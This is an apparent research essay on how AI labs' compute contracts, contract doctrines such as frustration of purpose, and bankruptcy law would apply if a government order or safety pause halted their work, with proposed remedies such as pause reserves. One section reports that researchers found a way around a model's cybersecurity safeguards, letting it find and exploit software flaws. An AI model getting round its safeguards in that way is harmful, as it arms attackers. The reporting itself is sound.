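OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a ban on OpenAI alone should also trigger the 30-day exit, because the clause refers to "any failure or delay" without specifying whose. This argument is probably weak, because OpenAI's main promise is to pay and it doesn't promise to use the machines, so leaving them idle isn't a failure to perform.

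Meta has less protection under its 2023 contract with CoreWeave, whose force majeure clause excuses only the supplier. If a government shut down the service, Meta would get relief from its fees only after the interruption had lasted for a set period, the length of which CoreWeave redacted.

Anthropic's full contracts aren't public, but a government order against Anthropic wouldn't be the kind of supplier breach that lets it leave its largest cloud agreements.

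### The rules when a contract is silent

Two legal doctrines can excuse a party when the contract doesn't settle the matter. Impracticability applies when an unforeseen event makes a party's performance impossible or extremely burdensome. Frustration of purpose applies when an event destroys the reason for the contract, even though both sides could still perform it.

Judges often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law by the American Law Institute. Under section 261, impracticability requires an event that both sides assumed wouldn't happen, and the party asking for relief must not have caused the event or accepted its risk. Section 264 treats a government order as an event of this kind, so a lab would meet the first requirement fairly easily. But the lab's obligation is to pay, so it would still have to show that the order made payment impracticable.

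If a regulator bans a lab from selling its models, the lab can still legally pay its suppliers. It may run out of money because of the ban, but courts treat that as a risk taken by anyone who promises to pay. Otherwise, suppliers would lose the contract's protection just when the customer was in trouble. An order that made the payment itself illegal, such as sanctions on the supplier, would be different.

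Frustration of purpose suits a lab better because it doesn't require payment to be impossible. Under section 265, the order would have to substantially defeat the lab's main purpose in signing, not just make the contract less profitable. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* says the defense works in New York only where an event has left little sense in performing the contract. The law firm adds that arguments based on impossibility rarely get past the early stages of a lawsuit.

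Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, excuses a seller who fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. The section mentions only sellers, but under an official comment the excuse may also cover buyers whose contract depends on a specific venture. This might help a lab that had bought chips for one named training project. Cloud capacity is usually a service rather than a good, so courts would probably apply the general doctrines to cloud contracts instead.

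Equipment leases fall under another part of the Code, which can be harsher on the customer. In a finance lease, the lessor buys equipment the customer wants, and its main role is to provide the money. Once a business customer accepts the equipment, its promise to pay becomes irrevocable, which lawyers call a "hell or high water" obligation. The company that banks and Blackstone are funding to buy Broadcom chips for Anthropic looks much like such a lessor. If its leases qualify as finance leases, Anthropic would owe the rent even if a government order made the chips useless to it.

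### A gas buyer and a pollution rule

The closest precedent for a take-or-pay contract is the Tenth Circuit's *International Minerals and Chemical Corporation v. Llano, Incorporated* (1985). International Minerals, which ran a potash plant in New Mexico, agreed in 1972 to buy gas from Llano. It had to take at least 4,800 million BTU a day or pay for the shortfall at the end of the year.

In December 1978 the state limited how much dust potash plants could release. International Minerals considered several ways to clean up its boilers, concluded that none would work, and replaced them with a chemical process that needed much less gas. The boilers had used about 60% of its gas, so the company took less than the minimum during the last 18 months of the contract. A trial court ordered it to pay $3.44 million for gas it hadn't taken, although Llano had sold that gas to others at a higher price.

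The appeals court reversed the decision on grounds other than the force majeure clause. It held that the clause, which covered interference by civil authorities, could at most excuse International Minerals from taking the gas. A take-or-pay buyer can perform either by taking the goods or by paying without taking them, so if a rule makes taking them impracticable, the buyer still has to pay. The court also considered International Minerals' notice inadequate, because the company had telephoned Llano about lower gas use without mentioning the pollution rule.

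International Minerals won because of a separate clause on its minimum bill. The clause required the two companies to adjust the minimum if International Minerals was "unable to receive gas" for reasons beyond its reasonable control. The court interpreted "unable" to mean that taking the gas was impracticable, and decided that International Minerals owed nothing for the gas it hadn't taken.

A lab without such a clause would probably lose on the same reasoning. The public part of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI doesn't appear to have one that covers orders against OpenAI. Even a lab with the clause could struggle to rely on it, because a lab that can't train models may still be able to use the machines to serve customers, whereas International Minerals had no other use for the gas.

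Other take-or-pay buyers have done worse. LexPlug's *Hanover Petroleum Corp. v. Tenneco Inc. Case Brief* describes a 1988 Louisiana case in which the court held that weak demand and changes in regulation didn't excuse a gas buyer, because the contract existed to allocate those risks. An AI law that only made a lab's models harder to sell would probably count as the same kind of market risk. *The Take-or-Pay Wars* (Medina, 1991) similarly concludes from the gas disputes that courts don't rescue a company from a bad bargain.

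### Wartime orders and pandemic rents

Courts have also had to decide who pays when a government closes or restricts a business. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a car dealer leased a site in Beverly Hills for five years from September 1941, mainly to sell new cars. In January 1942 the US government stopped new-car sales and then allowed them only to priority buyers. The landlord offered to lower the rent and allow other uses of the site, but the dealer left in March.

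The California Supreme Court held that the dealer still owed rent because the government had restricted his business without ending it, and the site remained valuable for other uses. The court also considered the risk foreseeable, because the country was already preparing for war when he signed the lease. A ban on large training runs would leave a lab in a similar position, since it could still use the machines for other work.

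In *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr* (1918), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a wartime government order had ended a construction contract. A company had agreed in July 1914 to build a reservoir within six years, and in February 1916 the government ordered it to stop. The contract allowed extra time for delays, but the Lords decided that this didn't cover an interruption so long and uncertain that the job would have been a different one when work resumed.

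The builder was more like a cloud supplier than a lab, because the government had banned the work the builder had promised to do. The case still helps a lab by showing that an order of unknown length can end a contract that would have survived a short delay.

Courts disagreed about whether tenants owed rent during the COVID-19 pandemic, largely because the leases differed. In the 2020 *Hitz Restaurant Group* case, the governor of Illinois had banned indoor dining, and the restaurant's lease excused duties that government orders prevented or delayed. The bankruptcy court accepted that this clause could excuse rent. But the restaurant could still have used its kitchen, about a quarter of the space, for takeaway food, so the court held that it owed at least a quarter of the rent while the ban lasted.

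In *The Gap v. Ponte Gadea* (2021), a federal court in New York ruled against a clothing chain that had stopped paying rent on its closed stores. The lease expressly kept rent due under government controls in a public emergency, so the chain had accepted that risk and couldn't use frustration of purpose to avoid it. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also expressly keeps payments due despite government action, so OpenAI's position is closer to the clothing chain's than to the restaurant's.

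The contract's wording can greatly change how much a lab owes. Suppose a lab pays $100 million a year for machines and uses 60% of them for training and 40% to serve customers. A regulator then bans training for six months, during which $50 million falls due.

- If the contract keeps payments due whatever a government does, the lab owes the full $50 million.
- If the clause resembles the restaurant's, a court might excuse payment for the machines the lab can't use, leaving $20 million.
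- If the clause resembles International Minerals', the lab owes $20 million if it has no other use for the training machines, but $50 million if it could use them to serve customers.

### Five kinds of order

The table applies these rules to a US lab whose contract keeps payments due, as CoreWeave's does.

| Order | Would the lab still have to pay? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Almost certainly | The machines have other uses |
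| Ban on releasing one model | Almost certainly | The lab can sell other models |
| Ban on all AI work by the lab | Probably, unless the ban is very long | The lab can still pay, but the contract may have lost its purpose |
| Order to the data centre to shut down | Probably not for cloud services, but perhaps for leased chips | The supplier can't provide the service |
| Voluntary accord | Yes | The lab chose to stop |

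A training ban would be a weak basis for frustration of purpose even if the lab had bought the machines mainly for training. CoreWeave's contract lets OpenAI use them for its business operations in general, and serving customers is part of that business. A contract limited to one training project would give the lab a stronger argument.

The effect of a ban on all AI work is harder to predict. If the ban lasted six months, a seven-year contract would still have more than 90% of its term left, so a court would probably expect the lab to keep paying. If the ban had no end date, the lab could argue that renting the machines no longer served any purpose. The supplier would reply that it had kept them ready as promised, and that the contract put the risk of government action on the lab.

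A pause could cost a lab far less if the government ordered the data centre operator, rather than the lab, to stop the same work. If a regulator with authority over CoreWeave made it suspend the service, OpenAI's fees to CoreWeave would normally stop. CoreWeave would bear the loss and still owe interest to its lenders.

Closing the data centre is less likely to excuse a lab from paying for leased chips. A lessor that has already delivered the chips may have done everything it promised, and the closure wouldn't necessarily change that. The lab might still owe rent on the chips while owing nothing for power and space.

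A voluntary accord between labs wouldn't excuse anyone, because each lab would have chosen to join. The effect of a government request is less clear. The Tenth Circuit pointed to an earlier case in which the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late after voluntarily prioritizing military equipment for the Vietnam War at the government's request. The court in that case excused the delay even though the government had issued no mandatory order. A lab that slowed its work at a government's request could cite the case to excuse a late delivery to a customer, but it would still have to pay its own suppliers.

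### Orders a lab foresaw, caused or asked for

Under the New York rule in *Kel Kim*, an event excuses a party only if it couldn't have foreseen the event or guarded against it in the contract. OpenAI signed its master agreement with CoreWeave in May 2025, before the US government had forced a leading lab to take a model offline. Anthropic signed with Nscale in August 2026, two months after the government forced Anthropic to do so. A supplier could also cite Dario Amodei's calls for laws that would slow AI development to argue that Anthropic could have foreseen a pause. The *Restatement* is less strict, because an event can be foreseeable without either side having accepted the risk of it.

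Labs that caused an order would have more trouble avoiding payment. CoreWeave's force majeure clause doesn't protect a company whose own negligence led to the event. Suppose OpenAI's agents used CoreWeave's machines to hack another company, and a regulator ordered CoreWeave to disconnect those machines. If the hacking broke the contract's acceptable use rules, OpenAI could lose its usual relief from fees and have to pay for machines it wasn't allowed to use.

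CoreWeave couldn't end the contract over the unlawful use itself. It could only claim compensation for losses covered by the agreement, so breaking a pause order wouldn't release OpenAI from the contract either.

A lab that asks for a law is less likely to lose the excuse than one that causes a government order. Under an official comment to the Uniform Commercial Code, a party gets no relief if it "causes or colludes in inducing" the government action it relies on. International Minerals had helped write the pollution rule and was instrumental in getting two of its compliance options included. It had also complied before the final deadline. The appeals court didn't hold either against it, because the rule served public health and courts want companies to cooperate with regulators.

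By that standard, a lab could probably campaign for a general safety law without losing its defences. Its position would be much weaker if it privately asked a regulator for an order against itself to get out of a contract. A supplier that suspected this could ask a court for the lab's emails with the regulator.

The length of the order matters too. A temporary order usually suspends a duty without ending it, so a lab that won relief for three months would normally have to resume payments afterwards. If the contract set a minimum spend for its whole term, the supplier might also argue that the lab could make up the missed spending later.

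### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced a leading lab to take a model offline for the first time. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export-control directive to block both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, while its other models stayed available.

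The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers on a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. With this technique, the model found software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so a ban on foreign users became a worldwide shutdown.

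Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws and that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denies this.

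The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic added a filter that detects the reported technique and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 stayed limited to a few approved US organisations.

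No published account mentions a supplier excusing a payment because of the order. Anthropic's compute cost about $61 million a day in the second quarter, or $1.1 billion over 18 days. Most of it was still usable because the order didn't stop Anthropic from training models or selling Opus, and the company was short of compute. It may never have asked its suppliers for relief. According to thezvi, a draft prospectus written after the suspension still listed Anthropic's largest cloud minimums as payable regardless of use.

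If Anthropic had asked to be excused from payment, its suppliers could have replied that the order covered only two models, so the machines were still useful, and that it addressed only foreign users, so Anthropic had chosen to cut off Americans as well. Anthropic could have answered the second point with the *Llano* case, in which the buyer shut down its boilers because no suitable way of keeping them complied with the rule. But that would have shown only that the order caused the shutdown, not that Anthropic couldn't pay.

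Even under the terms of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, an 18-day interruption would have been too short to trigger the 30-day exit right. The dispute over recklessness would also have mattered, because that contract's force majeure clause does not protect a negligent party. A court might have had to decide whether Anthropic had tested its safeguards carefully enough.

Amazon's role in the events is awkward because Anthropic has promised it at least $110 billion. A supplier that got a customer shut down in bad faith would struggle to charge it for idle machines. Reporting a security flaw isn't bad faith, though, and Amazon told Fox that governments often ask it about security risks.

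The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* describes the outcome as a fragile truce. A longer order covering all of a lab's models would test its contracts much harder, because the lab couldn't use the machines for another product.

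### Insolvency

A lab that can't get relief from its suppliers or a court could eventually file for bankruptcy. Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors, who must stop most attempts to collect old debts. With the court's approval, it can also reject contracts that neither side has finished performing, including cloud agreements and leases.

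Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy counts as a breach, so the supplier can claim damages alongside the lab's other creditors. Suppose a lab rejects a contract with $500 million left to pay, and the supplier rents the machines to someone else for $350 million. The supplier can claim the other $150 million. If creditors without collateral receive 40 cents on the dollar, the supplier gets $60 million.

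The CoreWeave contracts work similarly when a customer stops paying and CoreWeave terminates. Meta would owe all its remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earned by selling the machines or renting them out again. CoreWeave redacted the amount OpenAI would owe, but CoreWeave has to make its best efforts to find another user and deduct the proceeds.

Bankruptcy law gives tenants of buildings more protection, generally limiting a landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining lease, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years. If Anthropic's 20-year, $9.1 billion deal with Riot counts as a lease of a building, Riot could claim about $1.4 billion of future rent if Anthropic rejected it at the start. This limit doesn't apply to chip leases, which make up much more of Anthropic's bill.

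Suppliers would probably know in advance about a bankruptcy. OpenAI has to warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay its fees within the next four months. Under the contract, either company can terminate if the other files for bankruptcy, but US bankruptcy law usually prevents a supplier from doing so when the customer is reorganising.

After its share sales, Anthropic had enough cash to pay its bills for about two years without revenue, so only a very long ban would be likely to bankrupt it. OpenAI could go bankrupt sooner because it depends more on money it hasn't raised. Bankruptcy could also make a lab less careful once the order ended. Shareholders would probably lose most of their investment, and creditors would have good reason to press the lab to resume sales early or sell its models to another company.

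## Contract terms and reserves that would make a pause affordable

A lab that can't rely on a court to excuse its compute bills could prepare for a pause by negotiating more flexible contracts or setting money aside. A cash reserve is the easiest option to arrange because it doesn't require a supplier's consent. Holding enough cash to cover a complete six-month pause would cost Anthropic roughly $1.6 billion a year. Most of the helpful contract terms come from the gas industry, and they don't appear in the published summaries of Anthropic's contracts.

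| Remedy | Who has to agree | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up right | Supplier, probably its lenders | Supplier must provide extra compute later | Common in gas; suggested here by analogy |
| Lower yearly minimum | Supplier, probably its lenders | Higher price per unit | Common in gas; suggested here by analogy |
| Price reopener | Supplier, probably its lenders | The price can also rise | Used in gas; suggested here by analogy |
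| Safety suspension clause | Supplier, lenders and guarantors | Someone must cover the supplier's debt | Suggested here by analogy |
| Exit window | Supplier | The lab loses the machines | Anthropic has one with SpaceX |
| Resale | Often the supplier | Lower rent, and rivals may get the machines | Some start-ups do it |
| Pause reserve | The lab alone | Interest on money it can't use | Anthropic has the cash but no known reserve |
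| Shared pause | Other labs, probably a government | Lost revenue at every lab | Proposed since 2023; no binding scheme |

### Make-up rights

If a gas buyer pays for gas it doesn't take, a make-up right lets it collect that gas in a later year. According to Gas Strategies' *Take or Pay*, the buyer then pays either nothing more or an amount that reflects changes in indexed prices.

Suppose a lab must buy at least $100 million of compute a year for five years. It stops everything for six months in the second year, then needs extra compute to catch up.

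| Year | Compute used | Payment without a make-up right | Payment with a make-up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 (six-month pause) | $50 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $120 million | $120 million | $100 million |
| 4 | $120 million | $120 million | $100 million |
| 5 | $110 million | $110 million | $100 million |
| Total | $500 million | $550 million | $500 million |

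The make-up right saves the lab $50 million, but only after the pause ends. It therefore makes a pause cheaper for a lab with cash reserves but does little for one that is about to run out of money.

Gas contracts also limit when the buyer can collect gas it has paid for but not taken. Law Insider's *Common use of Makeup Gas Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause under which the buyer must first take the current period's minimum, and the sellers needn't deliver more than the normal daily quantity. Under such terms, a lab that used all its machines every day could never collect its unused compute. Law Insider's *Common use of Recovery Period Clause in Contracts* includes a clause that solves this by extending the contract until the buyer has taken what it paid for. The lab in the example could then use its $50 million of compute in the first half of a sixth year.

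A right to make up unused compute later should be the easiest remedy for suppliers to accept, because they receive full payment during the pause and can keep paying their lenders. But unlike gas left in the ground, unused computing time can't be saved for the next year, so the supplier has to provide the make-up compute from machines it could have rented to someone else. It could recover some of that cost by renting out the idle machines during the pause.

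Anthropic may already have something similar to a make-up right with Amazon and Google, if those two companies check for a shortfall only at the end of the contract. A make-up right also has a safety drawback, because it gives the lab extra compute just after a pause, which could speed up capability research unless the lab limits how it uses the machines.

### Lower minimums and price reopeners

Gas buyers often don't have to pay for the whole contract quantity. Shearman & Sterling's *Take-or-Pay in Commodity Supply Contracts* (2020) gives typical minimums of 70% to 95%, often with a lower percentage for each month than for the year, so that a buyer can catch up after a bad month. Some contracts also let the buyer reduce the quantity in advance, and some cap what the buyer owes for shortfalls. According to the law firm King & Spalding, buyers of liquefied natural gas may be able to ask later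 for the quantity they didn't take.

Minimums in that range would let a lab that otherwise used its machines evenly stop completely for about two and a half to sixteen weeks a year. Unlike a make-up right, they would save the lab money during the pause.

How far a supplier could lower the minimum payment depends on its debt. The supplier in the earlier example received $100 million a year and needed $85 million for its loan, rent and power. It could accept a minimum payment of 85%, which would allow a stop of nearly eight weeks, and still cover its costs. It would want a higher price, since it would lose its whole profit in any year when the lab paid only the minimum.

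A price reopener lets either side ask for a new price when the market price has moved far from the contract price. According to Medina, US pipeline companies needed such relief in the 1980s because they had promised to buy gas at fixed or rising prices and could no longer resell it for what they paid.

A reopener would help a lab if compute became cheaper. According to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a newsletter that is very pessimistic about the industry, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2026 that SpaceX had cut rental prices for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35%. But Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the price of renting Nvidia's older H100 chips on one-year contracts rose by 60% over the year to October. A lab that paused then could have faced a higher bill under a reopener.

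One lab's pause probably wouldn't move the market price of compute much, so a price reopener would do little for a lab that paused alone. If all the leading labs paused together, the price could fall sharply and the reopener would be worth a lot. But the supplier's loan payments would stay the same, so its lenders would probably resist the clause.

### Suspending payments for safety

A contract could also reduce a lab's payments when the lab halts work for safety. The reduction might apply when a model reaches a named threshold, such as the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, or when an outside evaluator finds that work should stop. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already stops the fees when certain events suspend the service, so the two companies could add a safety halt to those events.

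CoreWeave would object that it still owed its lenders. A compromise would be for the lab to pay a standby fee that covers the supplier's costs, minus whatever the supplier earns by renting the machines to others. Under the $100 million contract, a six-month halt would work like this:

- The lab would normally owe $50 million, of which the supplier needs $42.5 million for its costs.
- If the supplier earns $30 million from other customers, the lab pays $12.5 million and saves $37.5 million.
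- If nobody rents the machines, the lab pays $42.5 million and saves only $7.5 million.

The clause is therefore worth most when compute is scarce. A lab that wanted more protection would have to persuade the supplier, or an insurer, to bear the risk that no other customer will take the compute.

Lenders and guarantors would often need to approve a clause that let a lab suspend payments during a pause. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* describes a company that borrowed roughly $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed up to $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic could suspend the rent, Broadcom might have to pay, so it would want a higher fee or a strict limit on how long a pause could last.

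A lender that knew of past problems with take-or-pay contracts would look closely at any clause that let a lab stop paying. King & Spalding mention a project whose lenders and their lawyers had approved a contract as take-or-pay when it was not. In another case, a gas buyer got its contractual minimum reduced because market demand had fallen.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have another reason to be wary, because they also distribute Anthropic's models. According to Mint's *Explained*, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through them. A full stop would cost them sales commissions as well as cloud fees.

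### Stopping a lab from using the clause to escape a bad deal

Buyers who are paying too much look for ways out of their contracts. In 1988 British Gas signed long-term take-or-pay contracts with Shell and Esso for North Sea gas. Akin Gump's *Talking about take or pay* (2021) reports that the contract price was later well above the market price. Output from the Sole Pit field had also fallen, and the sellers made up the shortfall with gas from elsewhere, which British Gas had to buy at the contract price. British Gas argued that the low output was a breach of contract, but it won no damages, according to CMS's *Oil & Gas*.

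A lab whose rival could rent the same chips for 35% less would have a similar motive. It could announce a safety halt, stop paying, and quietly move the work to a cheaper supplier.

Several contract terms would make it harder for a lab to claim a pause just to avoid paying for compute. The contract could require the lab to pause the work at all its suppliers and bar it from renting replacement machines. An outside evaluator, rather than the lab, could decide whether the threshold for a pause had been crossed. The lab could also owe a fixed part of the bill during a pause, so that a false alarm would still cost it money.

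The contract should define the threshold instead of referring to the lab's current safety policy, because labs can rewrite those policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But a threshold written in 2026 may be a poor guide to the dangers of 2031, so a long contract would also need a way to update the threshold.

### Exit windows

An exit window lets a lab leave a contract on set dates or after a notice period, as Anthropic can with SpaceX from 2027. A lab could get a similar effect by signing several shorter contracts that end in different years. If a fifth of its commitments expired each year, it could choose not to renew that fifth during a long pause, without needing its suppliers' consent.

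Suppliers had little reason to agree to this in 2026. Hindustan Times reports that established suppliers were demanding multiyear contracts with larger down payments. Microsoft required customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026).

Exiting a contract also works poorly for a short pause, because the lab gives up machines it will want back. Exame reports that Microsoft had a "use it or lose it" policy that let it cut off customers whose servers sat idle for a few hours. Nothing suggests that this policy applies to Anthropic's much larger contract, but a smaller company that paused could lose its access and have to wait to get it back.

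### Reselling idle capacity

Companies that own their data centres already rent out spare machines. SpaceX, which built its data centres to train its own models, charges Google $920 million a month in addition to what it earns from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. Meta was reported in July 2026 to be planning a similar business. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) says Meta's shares rose by more than 10% on the news.

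Some companies that rent their machines have also started subletting them. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December 2026 that brokers had seen AI start-ups quietly trying to offload capacity. A summary by the Taiwanese newspaper site 聯合新聞網 adds that one well-known start-up was reselling compute despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Another broker had expected AI companies to rent out their machines between training runs, which is close to what a lab would do in a training pause.

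Suppose the lab in the example sublets all its machines during a six-month pause. If it gets 15% less than it pays, the pause costs it $7.5 million in rent instead of $50 million. If it gets 35% less, the cost is $17.5 million.

It is unclear which discount is more realistic. The Information found that prices for multiyear rentals had dropped considerably, while TechCrunch reported that several price indexes were fairly stable. Those indexes rely mainly on data from specialist AI clouds, so they may not reflect prices at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

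A frontier lab would find it harder to resell compute than a start-up does. OpenAI needs CoreWeave's consent to resell, and few companies could take over several gigawatts at short notice. Most that could are rival labs, which might use the machines to train stronger models. The lab could require its subtenants to use the machines only for serving customers, but it would need a way to verify this. Even then, a rival could serve its customers on the rented machines and switch its own to training.

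### Money set aside for a pause

A pause reserve is cash that a lab keeps for a pause and doesn't count as available for expansion. Anthropic came close to promising one in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. The online post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the company as saying that the policy implicitly required it to pause training if safety measures fell behind. The policy also committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could support such a pause.

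With no revenue, Anthropic would spend about $44 billion in six months at its current rate, or about $67 billion after October 2027, when its compute payments rise. If it paused training for six months and revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would need about $10 billion beyond that revenue now, or about $33 billion after October 2027.

A reserve costs the lab the difference between what it pays to raise the money and what it earns by investing it safely. thezvi puts the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%, and ten-year US government bonds paid about 4.9% in late November. At those rates, holding $44 billion would cost about $1.6 billion a year, or roughly 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the next twelve months.

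Anthropic already has this much cash, but its leaders can spend it on anything. Bank credit is even less dependable, because a bank might refuse to lend once the lab's revenue had stopped. UA.News reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, which implies credit lines of about $15 billion on top of its cash and investments.

A lab could make the reserve more credible by having an independent trustee hold the money in a separate account and release it only for a safety pause. This would also show rivals that the lab could afford to stop, whereas a large compute contract suggests that it could not. OpenAI would find such a reserve much harder to fund because it still spends more than it earns.

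The reserve should cover staff as well as machines. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that researchers whose projects stop may push their leaders to resume, or may leave for a rival. It suggests giving them early warning, other work or paid leave. In a comment on the essay, a reader recommends paying staff mainly in money, because shares in a lab's future profits would lose much of their value during a pause.

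### Pausing together

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that all frontier labs test their models for dangerous abilities. A lab that found a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model would stop developing it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. The labs would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett's "Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a coordinated pause: voluntary pauses backed by public pressure, an agreement between labs, a single auditor that tests every lab's models, and a legal requirement. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett suggest that an outside body could reduce this risk by passing warnings between labs.

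Their scheme would be expensive for labs with today's bills. Labs would have to pause releases as well as training, and restrict access to similar models they were already selling. A lab could lose revenue because a rival's model had failed a test. The paper notes that labs should plan other uses for computing power left idle by a pause, but it predates the largest contracts and doesn't say how labs would pay for those contracts.

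The single-auditor version would fit well with a safety suspension clause, since the auditor's warning could also trigger the reduced payments. Suppliers would have one public test to examine instead of one per lab. But all their largest customers would halt at once, leaving hardly anyone to rent the machines. Resale and standby fees would save the labs little in a shared pause, so reserves would matter more.

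Later proposals rely more on governments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes a case in which a shared slowdown can be stable, as in the earlier two-lab game. In his example, a developer that races alone creates a 50% chance of human extinction, compared with 10% if neither races. He is fairly pessimistic about national regulation of companies, but has more hope for it than for agreements between countries.

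Anthropic argues in its current scaling policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Amodei's September 2026 proposal and the AI Futures Project's options for regulation aim to slow several labs at once, but neither focuses on what the labs would owe their suppliers. A law ordering a shared pause could also address those obligations, for example by suspending minimum payments and offering suppliers temporary loans to cover their debt.
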